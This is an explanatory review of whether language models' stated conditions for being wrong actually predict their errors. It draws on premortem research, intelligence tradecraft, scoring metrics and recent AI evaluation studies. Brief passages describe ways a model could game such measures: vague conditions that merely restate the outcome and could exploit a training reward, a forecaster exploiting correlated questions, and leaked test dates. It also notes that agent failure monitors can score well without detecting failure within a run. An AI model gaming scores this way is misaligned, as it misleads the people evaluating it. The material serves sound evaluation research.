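# Do language models' stated conditions for being wrong predict when they are wrong?

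## What is a stated failure condition, and what would make it useful?

A stated failure condition is a circumstance that whoever gives an answer identifies in advance as one in which the answer would be wrong or should change. People who get advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also ask for these conditions, and the models often include a few unasked. The conditions are a safeguard only if they relate to when the advice fails or to how the model arrived at it, and fluent wording doesn't guarantee either.

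Suppose the owner of an eight-person design studio in Manchester describes the business to a model and asks whether to sign a five-year lease on an office. The model recommends signing. It adds that the recommendation would be wrong:

- if the lease lets the landlord end it early to redevelop the building;
- if market conditions change;
- if this turns out to be a bad deal;
- if an earthquake destroys the building.

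The owner can act only on the redevelopment condition, because half an hour's reading before signing will show whether the contract contains such a clause. Some market condition changes in every five-year period, so "if market conditions change" applies to every lease, good or bad, and doesn't help the owner tell which kind this one is. A damaging earthquake would make the lease a bad choice, but Manchester hardly ever has one, and it would count equally against every other office in the city.

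A stated failure condition is useful only if someone can check whether it holds without already knowing how the advice turned out, preferably while there is still time to act. "If this turns out to be a bad deal" does not meet this requirement. The recommendation is wrong exactly when the condition holds, but the condition is empty because the only way to find out whether it holds is to find out whether the recommendation was wrong.

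A *stated condition* is a circumstance the model names under which its answer would be wrong or should change. An *assumption* is something the answer takes for granted, such as that the studio will still need desks for eight in year four. A way the assumption could prove false ("if the studio shrinks to three people") is a possible failure condition, but many assumptions can prove false without making the answer wrong. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and tells analysts to state the ones that matter, which are those that are the linchpin of the argument or fill an important gap in the information.

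A *caveat* is any warning that accompanies an answer, even one that names no circumstance, such as "speak to a solicitor first". *Confidence* is a statement of how likely the answer is to be right. A *crux* is a sub-question whose answer could change the conclusion. For example, "Can the landlord end the lease early?" restates the redevelopment condition as a question.

### Claims about the model and claims about the world

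"My answer would change if X" and "my answer is wrong if X" need different evidence, though they sound interchangeable in conversation. "My answer would change if the landlord could redevelop" is a claim about the model. Anyone can test it, without knowing anything about property, by adding the clause to the question, asking again, and checking whether the recommendation flips. Researchers call the altered input a *counterfactual*. "My answer is wrong if the landlord can redevelop" is a claim about the world, so asking the model again can't settle it. Testing it requires finding studios that signed leases with a redevelopment clause and comparing how they fared with studios that signed leases without one.

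A condition is *faithful* if it names what the model's answer depends on. It is *predictive* if errors are more common when it holds than when it does not. The redevelopment clause could easily be both. The model might switch to advising against the lease when the clause is added to the owner's description, and studio owners whose landlords held such a right might regret signing more often than those whose landlords did not.

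Suppose the model also tells the owner that it would advise against any office whose rent exceeded 10% of revenue. The statement is accurate, because raising the rent above 10% in the prompt reverses the recommendation. But suppose that studios paying more than 10% do no worse than studios paying less, and that the figure is just a rule of thumb from business articles. The condition is then faithful but useless for deciding about the lease, and an owner who follows it will turn down good offices. Someone auditing the model would still want to know about it, because it shows that the advice relies on a bad rule.

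A condition can also predict errors even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. The model might warn that its advice fails if the landlord is close to insolvency, a standard line in leasing guides, yet still recommend the lease to owners who mention that their landlord is nearly bankrupt. The landlord's finances then had no effect on the recommendation. But if studios with failing landlords do regret their leases more often, the warning still helps an owner who checks the landlord's accounts. If the accounts look bad, that owner also has good reason to discount the recommendation, since the model would have made it anyway.

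A stated failure condition is *decorative* if it is neither faithful nor predictive. "If market conditions change" is an example. The model gives the same recommendation when told that the market will change, so the condition isn't faithful. The condition also holds for every lease, so it can't predict which recommendations are wrong.

Evidence that a condition is faithful is also evidence that it is predictive only if the model's judgement is good. If the model weighs leases well, the facts that flip its answer will mostly be facts that make a lease bad, so a faithful list will also be predictive. When the model judges badly, a list can be faithful without being predictive, and that is when the owner most needs a predictive list.

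### Why "80% sure" is no substitute

Suppose 100 studios each get the same recommendation to sign a lease, marked "80% sure", and exactly 20 of them come to regret signing. Suppose also that 25 of the leases contain a redevelopment clause, and that 16 of the 20 regrets are among those 25. An owner who finds the clause should then put the chance that signing is right at 36% (9 in 25), and an owner who checks and finds no clause can put it at about 95% (71 in 75). The 80% is accurate across the 100 studios, but it gives owners no reason to check their leases for the clause.

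A condition on its own has the opposite gap. "If the landlord can redevelop" gives no idea how common such clauses are or how often landlords use them, and an owner without time to check everything needs to know. ODNI wants both from its analysts. They pick a probability term from a fixed scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80%. They also explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions, what follows if those assumptions prove incorrect and, where appropriate, which indicators would alter the judgment. (ODNI keeps the word "confidence" for the strength of the basis behind a judgment, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Research on language models mostly uses the word for the probability itself.)

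### Where the practice comes from

People asked one another for failure conditions long before they asked language models. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described a method for project teams. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person, working alone, writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. They take turns reading the reasons aloud, and the project manager later uses the list to strengthen the plan. In one session, on software for military air-campaign planners, a team member who had been silent throughout the kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

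Klein's article relies on a single 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, it found that people became 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for an outcome when they imagined it had already happened. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that participants produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers did not assess how good those reasons were. Klein added the word "correctly", which matters because people can produce a third more reasons just by adding vague ones such as "changing market conditions".

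Several later experiments measured confidence. In 2010, by Collins's account, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had already failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students consider a university's response to a possible security breach, and found that imagining failure lowered confidence more than imagining success or doing a filler task. However, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, could not reproduce a 2004 finding that students become less overconfident about an exam if they first list reasons they might do badly. Even a reliable drop in confidence would not show that people had named the right dangers.

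One study in Collins's review comes closer to testing the reasons. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave them 45 minutes with a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. A panel of senior academics, who didn't know which method each team had used, scored the risks the teams named and compared them with surprises from the historical project behind the scenario. Premortem teams named more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at naming the surprises. A test of stated conditions against an outcome should look roughly like this, though the study had only some twenty teams and checked their risks against a single project.

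Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, measured performance instead. Fifty-two Army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the standard military way of evaluating a plan. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less, and took no longer. Something in the procedure helped, but we can't tell from the number of fouls whether the cadets had foreseen the particular mistakes they avoided. The premortem produced no more reasons than a rival method, imagining the worst case, in an experiment with 72 people, but it produced more in another with 82.

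People also state weak conditions like those in the lease example. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three studies and a pilot with a total of 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered participants' confidence and shifted their reasons from skill and effort towards things outside their control, such as bad luck and the weather. Participants who did premortems took no more action to improve their results than the others did. People can also fail to act on more specific reasons. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams came up with 17.8 reasons for failure on average, and overcomplicated games were among the main ones, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

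CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* teaches intelligence analysts a structured technique called the key assumptions check. A set of online notes, *Key Assumptions Check*, describes how an analyst writes down the current line of analysis, lists every premise that must be true for it to hold, and challenges each one. The analyst then keeps only the premises the conclusion needs and considers what information would undermine them. The notes apply the check to the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC, where the initial theory was that a white man with military training was acting alone and driving a white van. The sniper was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. A check would have cast doubt on the van as a clue, since the suburbs had more than 70,000 white vans. But the notes apply the check with the answer already known, and the results are still uneven. They rate both "male"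 and "acting alone" as highly likely but not certain, even though the sniper had an accomplice.

In the RAND study *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found no agency that routinely measured whether such checks make analysis more accurate. The few experiments they could cite had mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one trial with analysts but had little effect in another, and developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. The researchers thought the techniques were unlikely to help once they became "box-checking exercises". In two controlled experiments, Burgman, Marcoci and Vercammen found obstacles to people reliably applying the criteria in ODNI's standards to intelligence reports.

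In a debating technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation, calls "double crux", two people who disagree look for a sub-question on which each would change their mind if their own answer proved wrong. Business partners who disagree about a lease, for example, might find that their disagreement depends on whether the landlord has the right to redevelop, and then read the contract. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model can identify such questions in advance.

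All the evidence on premortems and structured techniques concerns people, and part of the reason a premortem might help them has no obvious counterpart in a model. A premortem gives colleagues permission to raise problems they had kept quiet about in front of a boss, and a model that answers a single owner isn't in that position. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins instead credited the certainty that failure has already happened and the focus on reasons for it. A prompt can easily reproduce that framing, but studies of students and cadets can't show that it would work on a model.

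Some people have applied the practice to language models anyway. *Key Assumptions Check* describes a trial in which Scott Roberts had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, look for assumptions in a finished report on North Korean IT workers. It listed about 30, of "varying quality". It often overlooked evidence elsewhere in the report, which the software had given it in pieces. In *Assumption Harvesting*, Cheng (2026) taught eight students and young professionals in Taipei to ask a model what its answer relies on, and to consider what would make the advice wrong. Beforehand, none of them described systematically questioning a model's answers in this way, but they could often pick out the fragile assumptions once they saw a list. Cheng did not test whether the model's answers depended on the assumptions it listed, or whether its advice was wrong when those assumptions were false.

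## How can stated conditions be checked against outcomes?

To find out whether a model's advice fails more often when its stated conditions hold, a researcher has to:

1. collect each answer and its stated conditions before anyone knows the outcome;
2. have someone who doesn't know the outcome judge whether each condition held;
3. have someone else, who hasn't seen the conditions, judge whether the answer was right;
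4. compare the error rate when a condition held with the error rate when none did.

Researchers may collect few conditions unless they ask for them. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), models wrote procedures for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. The right procedure is sound only under certain assumptions about the data, but just 13 of the 534 responses that followed it (2.4%) named any of them. An added set of frontier models named at least one in 95 of 450 responses (21.1%). Researchers should ask for conditions on every answer, in the same words each time, so that the study isn't limited to answers where the model stated a condition unprompted.

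Once a judge has decided whether a condition held, that verdict has to stay fixed. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) recorded whether each response to a maths or science question contained a final answer, and froze those labels before judging whether the answers were correct. Similarly, for a lease, one person can read the contract and record whether it has a redevelopment clause before another finds out what happened to the studio.

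The best evidence that blind judging matters comes from medical trials. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a review, found that for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, odds ratios were on average 0.64 times as large when assessors knew who had received the treatment, which exaggerated its benefit. For objective and subjective outcomes combined, the ratio was 1.01, or practically no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, which covered 1,579 trials with yes-or-no outcomes, also found that unblinded assessors may inflate benefits, but rated the certainty of that evidence as low. By analogy, knowing the outcome should have little effect on how a judge rates an objective condition such as "the contract has a redevelopment clause", but a large effect on a subjective one such as "the landlord is difficult to deal with".

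Knowing the answer can also change where a judge looks. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested monitors that search a piece of step-by-step reasoning for its first error. When given the answer, the monitors missed 16.5% of the faulty pieces instead of 38.3%. But they also flagged a step that came too late in 34.7% of cases, up from 20.9%, which would fit a habit of working backwards from the conclusion. Someone who knows that a studio went out of business may similarly focus on its last months and overlook a clause from before the signing.

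### What to calculate

Suppose 1,000 business owners each ask a model about a decision. With each answer, the model states one condition, specific to that answer, that would make it wrong, and 300 of the answers turn out to be wrong.

| | Answer wrong | Answer right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition held | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Condition did not hold | 210 | 590 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

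The error rate is 45% when the condition held (90 of 200) and 26.25% when it did not (210 of 800). Three simple measures describe the difference:

- lift = P(wrong, given that the condition held) ÷ P(wrong) = 0.45 ÷ 0.30 = 1.5
- coverage of errors = P(condition held, given a wrong answer) = 90 ÷ 300 = 30%
- false-alarm rate = P(condition held, given a right answer) = 110 ÷ 700 ≈ 15.7%

None of the three measures (lift, coverage and false alarms) is enough alone. A condition that held in only two of the 1,000 cases, both with wrong answers, would have the highest possible lift, 3.3, but would cover less than 1% of the errors. Coverage equals lift multiplied by the share of cases in which a condition held (1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3), so a model can raise its coverage just by naming conditions that hold more often. Of the 200 owners who found that their condition held, 110 got a false alarm. They had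 received good advice, and some of them would have turned down a good deal because of the warning.

*Information gain* combines these considerations in one number, by measuring how much uncertainty about the answer disappears when someone checks the condition. The uncertainty of an event with probability p is its entropy, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

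Before anyone checks the condition, the uncertainty is H(0.30) = 0.881 bits. Afterwards it is H(0.45) for a fifth of the answers and H(0.2625) for the rest:

information gain = H(0.30) − [0.2 × H(0.45) + 0.8 × H(0.2625)] = 0.881 − 0.863 ≈ 0.018 bits

That is about 2% of the original uncertainty, so the owners remain almost as unsure as before, despite a lift of 1.5.

The *Brier score* gives a similar result. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of error and the outcome, counting a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, so lower is better. Someone who gives every answer a 30% chance of being wrong scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.2100. Someone who checks the stated conditions, and says 45% when they hold and 26.25% when they don't, scores 0.2044.

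### How many cases it takes

An improvement of 0.0056 is hard to distinguish from luck, because checking the condition makes many individual forecasts worse. The squared error falls by 0.1875 when the condition held and the answer was wrong, but rises by 0.1125 when the condition held and the answer was right. If the condition did not hold, the error rises by 0.054 for a wrong answer and falls by 0.021 for a right one. Weighted by how often each happens, these changes average 0.005625 with a standard deviation of about 0.0735. The standard error of an average over n cases is 0.0735 ÷ √n, so the improvement is two standard errors above zero when

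n = (2 × 0.0735 ÷ 0.005625)² ≈ 680.

A study of 680 resolved cases would still have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement, because if the true improvement is exactly two standard errors, about half of all studies that size will measure a smaller one. An 80% chance takes about 1,400 cases. Showing that the two error rates differ at all takes only about 170, since the gap between 45% and 26.25% is large compared with its standard error. A study can therefore be large enough to show that a condition is predictive but too small to show that checking it improves forecasts.

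These figures also assume that the cases are independent. If one recession ruins half the studios in Manchester, 680 local leases contain far less information than 680 leases from different years and cities. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes how a forecaster could exploit related questions in a set about US politics in 2025. It could guess who wins the presidential election and make every other forecast fit that guess, and half the time it would appear highly skilled.

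### How an empty condition can get a good score

The condition "if this turns out to be a bad deal" would do better on all these measures than any genuine condition. It holds in all 300 wrong cases and none of the right ones, so its lift is 3.3, its coverage 100%, its false-alarm rate zero and its information gain the full 0.881 bits. Giving the judge only material that existed before the outcome, such as the contract and the landlord's accounts, prevents this. A judge who can't decide from that material marks the condition unresolvable, and it scores zero. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) scores unresolvable questions as zero because dropping them would favour models that write vaguely. Conditions that merely restate the outcome become a more serious problem if developers use the score as a training reward.

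Some conditions merely restate the failure, but in a way that is harder to spot. For example, "if the studio can't afford the rent in year three" is specific and checkable, but by the time it holds, the lease has practically failed already. Judges should therefore record the earliest date on which they could have known that the condition held. The study should report separately the conditions that someone could have checked before the owner signed the lease, because the owner can use only those.

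Hindsight can make vague conditions score well. Suppose "if market conditions change" has nothing to do with which leases fail, but the judge knows how each one ended. The judge finds a relevant market change in 40% of the failures but only 20% of the successes, where there is nothing to explain. The condition then seems to have held in 120 wrong cases and 140 right ones, which gives an error rate of 46% and a lift of 1.54. This lift comes entirely from hindsight, yet it is higher than the one in the worked example. Blind judging removes this bias but doesn't make the condition less vague, so a second judge should rate a sample of the same conditions. If the two judges often disagree, the wording is too vague to test.

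A long list of conditions can cover many errors by chance. If a list has 20 conditions, unrelated to each other or to the errors, and each holds in a tenth of all cases, at least one will hold in 88% of cases (1 − 0.9²⁰). The list therefore covers 88% of the errors with a lift of only 1. Anyone who reports coverage should also report how often at least one condition held across all the answers. Limiting every list to the same length, say three conditions, also helps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* deals with the same problem, because it gives monitors credit for flagging a step near the real error, and a wider margin is easier to hit by chance. It compares each result with what the monitors would have scored by flagging equally often but choosing the step at random.

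### Conditions that only mark hard questions

A condition can pass all these checks just because it holds more often on hard questions. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 questions in the worked example are hard and the model gets half of them wrong, while the other 600 are easy and it gets a sixth of them wrong. Suppose also that the stated conditions hold for 170 hard questions and 30 easy ones, and that within each group they are unrelated to which answers are wrong. The model then gets 85 of the 170 wrong and 5 of the 30, which makes 90 errors in 200 cases, as in the table. The lift is again 1.5, even though the conditions don't help predict errors among questions of the same difficulty.

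Researchers have encountered this problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Many groups have built monitors that try to predict during a run whether it will fail. They usually report AUROC, the chance that the monitor ranks a random failure above a random success. Published values often fall between 0.85 and 0.94, while guessing would give 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses two programming tasks from the web framework Django to show that a high AUROC does not necessarily mean a monitor can detect failure from the run itself. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one task nine times and the other once. A hypothetical monitor uses no information from the run and gives every run its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 or 0.9.

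Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The monitor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and it ties on the 18 pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90. It does no better than chance at telling a failure from a success on the same task.

The same pattern appears in a large dataset of 80,036 recorded runs of a programming agent. A predictor that used only task difficulty scored 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. A predictor that read the first five turns of a run scored 0.686 overall, but only 0.543 when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task. The overall score is a weighted average of comparisons within tasks and across them, and more than 99.93% of the weight here falls on comparisons between different tasks or different models.

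The direct way to test stated conditions is to sample many *rollouts*, or complete responses, for each question and compare the right answers with the wrong ones. Suppose the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the same lease. If its stated conditions predict its errors, the conditions listed with its wrong answers should hold more often than those listed with its right answers. This works only if the lists vary between rollouts. Whether the lease has a redevelopment clause doesn't change between rollouts, so if every list mentions the clause, comparing rollouts can't show whether it predicts errors. The researcher can then group the questions by difficulty, such as by how often a different model gets them wrong, and compare error rates for leases with and without the clause within each group.

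*FeatureArc* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with a different warning sign, the failure of a test that a coding agent wrote for its own code. The study found 161 groups of attempts at the same stage of the same task in which some attempts ended with a passing self-test and others with a failing one. Comparing attempts within these groups controls for task difficulty. Code with a passing self-test passed 52.9% of the hidden tests on average, and code with a failing one passed 47.9%. The difference was only five percentage points, even though a failed test seems almost conclusive evidence that something is wrong.

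A sign that a question is hard is still useful, because an owner who learns that the model does badly on a certain kind of lease can pay a solicitor to read their lease. But if a stated condition holds, the owner shouldn't treat that as evidence against this particular recommendation.

### Swapping the lists

A further control tests how much of the lift comes from conditions specific to the question. The researcher pairs each question with the list of conditions the model wrote for a different question, and a blind judge decides whether those conditions hold. For example, the question about the Manchester studio might get the list written for an architect's office in Leeds. If the model's own lists have a lift of 1.5 and the swapped lists have a lift of 1.4, most of the lift comes from warnings that would apply to any lease.

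Conditions must be swapped only between questions on the same topic. If a design studio's list were compared with a restaurant's, the restaurant's condition about kitchen ventilation would never hold for the studio, and the studio's own list would look better merely because it was about offices. For similar reasons, the two questions should be about equally hard and their lists equally long. A single round of swaps doubles the work because the judge also has to assess every borrowed condition. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, use a related control that takes less work. They shuffle the labels on two sets of questions to see how much the sets would overlap by chance.

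If a model's list of stated conditions predicts its errors no better than a list borrowed from elsewhere, it may still be worth reading, but the reader could get the same warnings from a printed checklist.

### Conditions that never come up

Some conditions will never hold during a study. If no earthquake damages any of the 1,000 buildings, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence that such damage affects fewer than about 0.3% of similar buildings, but cannot estimate how often the advice fails when the damage does occur. The researcher should label such a condition "untested", because marking it as a failed prediction would penalise a model for naming rare but real dangers.

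Pooling rare conditions helps a little, since a thousand different conditions that each hold one time in a hundred will together produce about ten cases. A faster way is to search for cases deliberately, for example by collecting 200 leases with a redevelopment clause and 200 without one. The researcher can compare the two error rates directly. Lift and coverage depend on how common the clause is, so to calculate them the researcher has to reweight the sample to match the clause's share among ordinary leases.

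Models can also fail in ways that nobody listed. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new kind of failure. Their method builds on an estimator from 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 answers, the estimated chance that the next answer fails in a new way is 1.2%. A developer who keeps recalculating this figure and stops testing when it looks low enough will sometimes stop when it is low only by chance. Li and colleagues therefore derive an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid however often the developer recalculates it. Anyone who reports that a list covers 30% of errors could also report such a limit, since the 30%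 refers only to errors that have already happened.

### Four ways to run a test

The full test is slow, so researchers have mostly run quicker tests that cover parts of it. The redevelopment clause is a convenient way to compare them.

**One check is to change the input and rerun the model.** Adding the clause to the owner's description and asking again takes seconds and needs no outcome, but it can show only whether the condition is faithful. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this check. In one task, a model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers collected the model's prediction for every one and could see everywhere its answer changes. They then asked the model to alter a case so that its prediction would flip, and reran the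 altered case in a fresh conversation, where the original prediction could not influence the new one.

They counted an alteration as valid if the prediction flipped, and as minimal if no smaller alteration would have flipped it. Both matter for a stated condition. "I'd advise against signing if the rent tripled and the roof fell in" is almost certainly true of the model, but it gives the owner no idea how much rent is too much. With free-form advice there is no complete map, so a researcher can confirm that a change flips the answer but can't easily rule out that a much smaller one would do the same. (A related measure, normalized simulatability gain, scores how far an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to altered inputs.)

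The researcher can **wait for real outcomes** by sealing the recommendations and following the studios until their leases end. Only this design can show directly that a condition predicts errors in the world. Paleka and colleagues call the equivalent for forecasts, asking about events that have not happened and scoring the predictions later, the gold standard. With a five-year lease, the model will be long out of date by the time the results arrive.

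Checking advice raises two more problems that checking forecasts doesn't. Suppose a model advises business owners to sign an office lease, but warns that this advice is wrong if the lease contains a certain clause. An owner who signs and goes bankrupt might have gone bankrupt in any office, so the study needs a definition of "wrong", fixed in advance, that compares the lease with the owner's other options. Owners may also act on the warning. Those who find the clause and don't sign never have a failed lease, so a useful warning leaves fewer errors for it to predict. Researchers can avoid the second problem by having the model advise on leases that owners signed without its help.

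Testing models on past questions also avoids the wait for outcomes, but the answers can leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026 and the examiner could already know the result only if she had died. Search results can also leak information about later events. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. A model that has picked up the outcome in this way can list the condition that came true without having predicted it.

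Software provides old cases with unusually clear outcomes. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of changes to popular programs, in which the later change repaired a defect introduced by the earlier one, after a median of 88 days. They gave agents only the earlier task, then ran the tests from the later repair on the agents' code. On average, agents completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but did so without the defect in only 14.8%. Memorising the repairs would have raised the second figure, so leakage can't explain why it is low.

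However, the agents did not have to state any conditions, so the study measured the foresight shown in their code. The score also does not penalize false alarms, so an agent can guard against many imaginary problems without losing points, as long as its code still passes the tests.

A researcher can ask a model the same question many times and check whether its stated conditions include the points on which the responses differ. If some responses treat the landlord's right to redevelop as a serious threat and others dismiss it, the model's list of conditions ought to include that right. Reber and colleagues had models forecast basketball games and other events, compared the forecasts in pairs, and extracted the factual questions on which each pair disagreed. They could then check whether a model had named those questions in advance.

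The method doesn't require waiting for an outcome, and it can reveal dependencies that no single response mentions. But if every rollout misses the clause, there is no disagreement to expose the shared mistake. Reber and colleagues also count every disagreement equally, regardless of how much settling it would have changed the forecast. They leave open how to extend the method to reports, plans and code changes, where there is no single number to compare across responses.

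**An agent can inspect the environment before acting.** If it has access to the documents, it can open the lease and look for the clause before it signs. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure that makes the agent list specific ways its next action could be wrong before it gathers new evidence. The agent then investigates using steps that change nothing, and must mark each suspicion true, false or deferred. A single confirmed suspicion stops the action. Because the list is fixed before the investigation starts, the agent can't drop an inconvenient suspicion or replace it with an easier one.

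At the last action of a task, the procedure raised an objection in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. These figures are roughly the coverage of errors and the false-alarm rate defined above, except that they count only confirmed suspicions, not everything on the list. The real coverage may well be higher, because when an objection leads the agent to stop and repair its action, a failure that the procedure correctly predicted is recorded as a success.

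Inspection can show whether a condition holds, but not whether it matters. The agent must also mark as deferred any suspicion that depends on what happens after it acts, which includes much of what can go wrong with a five-year lease.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test on free-form advice. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) comes close in subject matter. Its researchers took 22 topics about everyday or professional decisions from real chatbot conversations and wrote 100 prompts that each offered two options. They altered the prompts under rules fixed in advance, and recorded a violation whenever the model's recommendation changed in a way the rules did not allow. But the researchers decided what to alter, so the results don't show whether a model could have named those changes itself. They also deliberately chose questions with no readily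 verifiable right answer, so there were no errors for a stated condition to predict.

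## Do models say which assumptions their answers rest on?

If a model doesn't state an assumption, users get no warning that the answer depends on it. Omissions are hard to detect in free-form advice, because nobody has a complete list of what the answer assumes. They are easier to study in database queries, because a researcher can write a request that leaves exactly one thing unspecified and check whether the model mentions it. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) does this with SpecBridge, a test for models that turn plain-English requests into SQL, a database query language.

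### Two ways to average a price

Suppose a shop rents out one film at $6 for two days and another at $6 for six days, and its owner asks for "the average rental price per day". One reading works out each film's daily price and averages the two:

($6 ÷ 2 + $6 ÷ 6) ÷ 2 = ($3 + $1) ÷ 2 = $2.00 per day

The other divides the average price by the average rental period:

$6 ÷ 4 = $1.50 per day

Neither reading is a mistake, but the second gives more weight to long rentals. In the film database that Xu and colleagues used, the choice can reverse a ranking. Of three film ratings they list, G is the most expensive per day on the first reading and the cheapest on the second.

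All four models in the study used the first reading. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna said there was a choice, but only Sonnet gave the second figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Sol didn't mention the choice. Yet "this is wrong if you meant the average price divided by the average rental period" would be an excellent condition to state, because the owner knows what they meant and can check it immediately.

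Choices like this have affected published research. Xu and colleagues cite an influential study that found that high public debt slows growth. The study averaged growth within each country first, so a country with one year of high debt counted as much as a country with many. When other economists corrected the data and counted every year equally, average growth in high-debt countries rose from −0.1% to 2.2% a year.

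### Failing to compute and failing to report

Each SpecBridge test consists of three requests that differ in a single phrase. One specifies one reading, another specifies a second reading, and the third leaves the choice open. The rest of the prompt is the same each time and instructs the model to write the query, to state "any consequential assumption" that the request doesn't settle, and to add queries for other readings without inventing readings. The researchers ran every query to see whether it gave the right result and used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge whether the explanation named the choice.

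Two authors reviewed the 307 sets of requests that passed automated checks, without seeing the models' results, and kept the 232 in which a reasonable analyst could mean either reading. They then removed the kinds of choice that existing benchmarks almost always settle the same way, which left 204 sets on 12 databases. The two readings give different answers in all 204.

The models answered 80–98% of the explicit requests correctly but did much worse on the open requests. Even in the sets where a model could compute both readings, Sonnet returned both in only 58%, GPT-6 Sol in 48%, Haiku in 31% and GPT-6 Luna in 15%. The prompt asked the models to name the choice, but they did so in only 38–70% of all sets.

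In 72–94% of the cases where a model left out a reading, depending on the model, it could compute that reading when asked for it alone. Xu and colleagues therefore call most of these omissions failures to report rather than failures to compute. A failure to compute calls for a more capable model, whereas a better procedure might fix a failure to report. But the test doesn't show whether the model considered the missing reading when it answered the open request.

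The models did not always state their assumptions, but the statements they made were reliable. When a model stated which reading it had used, its query matched that description in 99–100% of responses. When the wording allowed only one reading, each model wrongly described the choice as open in at most one of 204 responses.

The models seem to report an ambiguity when it shows in the wording of a request, but to miss it when it arises only in the code. Most requests about cutoffs gave a value "as the cutoff" without specifying whether the value itself counted, and models that could compute both readings returned both in 115 of 159 such cases. A request for the ten highest values doesn't specify how to handle a tie for tenth place, and no model returned both readings for more than one set of this kind. Counting also caused trouble. For a benchmark question about how many accounts in North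 Bohemia have dealt with a certain bank, a query that counts transactions returns 2,260, while one that counts accounts returns 55.

Comparing several answers from the same model would miss many of these choices between readings. In 55 of the sets, the researchers took five answers from each model without asking for explanations, and no model's five answers contained both readings in more than 14 sets. A single response from Sonnet with an explanation contained both in 34.

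The mix of the two kinds of failure also depends on the questions. On AMBROSIA, an existing set of ambiguously worded questions, the models could compute only 49–66% of the readings they missed, so failures to compute explain much more of the gap there.

### Deciding first and answering second

Xu and colleagues also tried separating interpretation from answering. The model first writes out each possible reading of a request as a full request, then answers each one in a separate call. The program runs all the queries, merges identical results, and shows the user one answer with the others as alternatives.

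The method's largest reported gain, 63 percentage points, is over a baseline that always gives a single answer and so can never return both readings. A comparison with an ordinary prompt that allows several answers is fairer. On 111 open requests, Sonnet returned both readings for 78 with the method and 64 with the ordinary prompt, and GPT-6 Sol for 62 and 47. On explicit requests, the share of correct queries rose from 94.6% to 96.1% for Sonnet and from 83.3% to 93.7% for GPT-6 Sol. The method used about two and a half calls per request instead of one.

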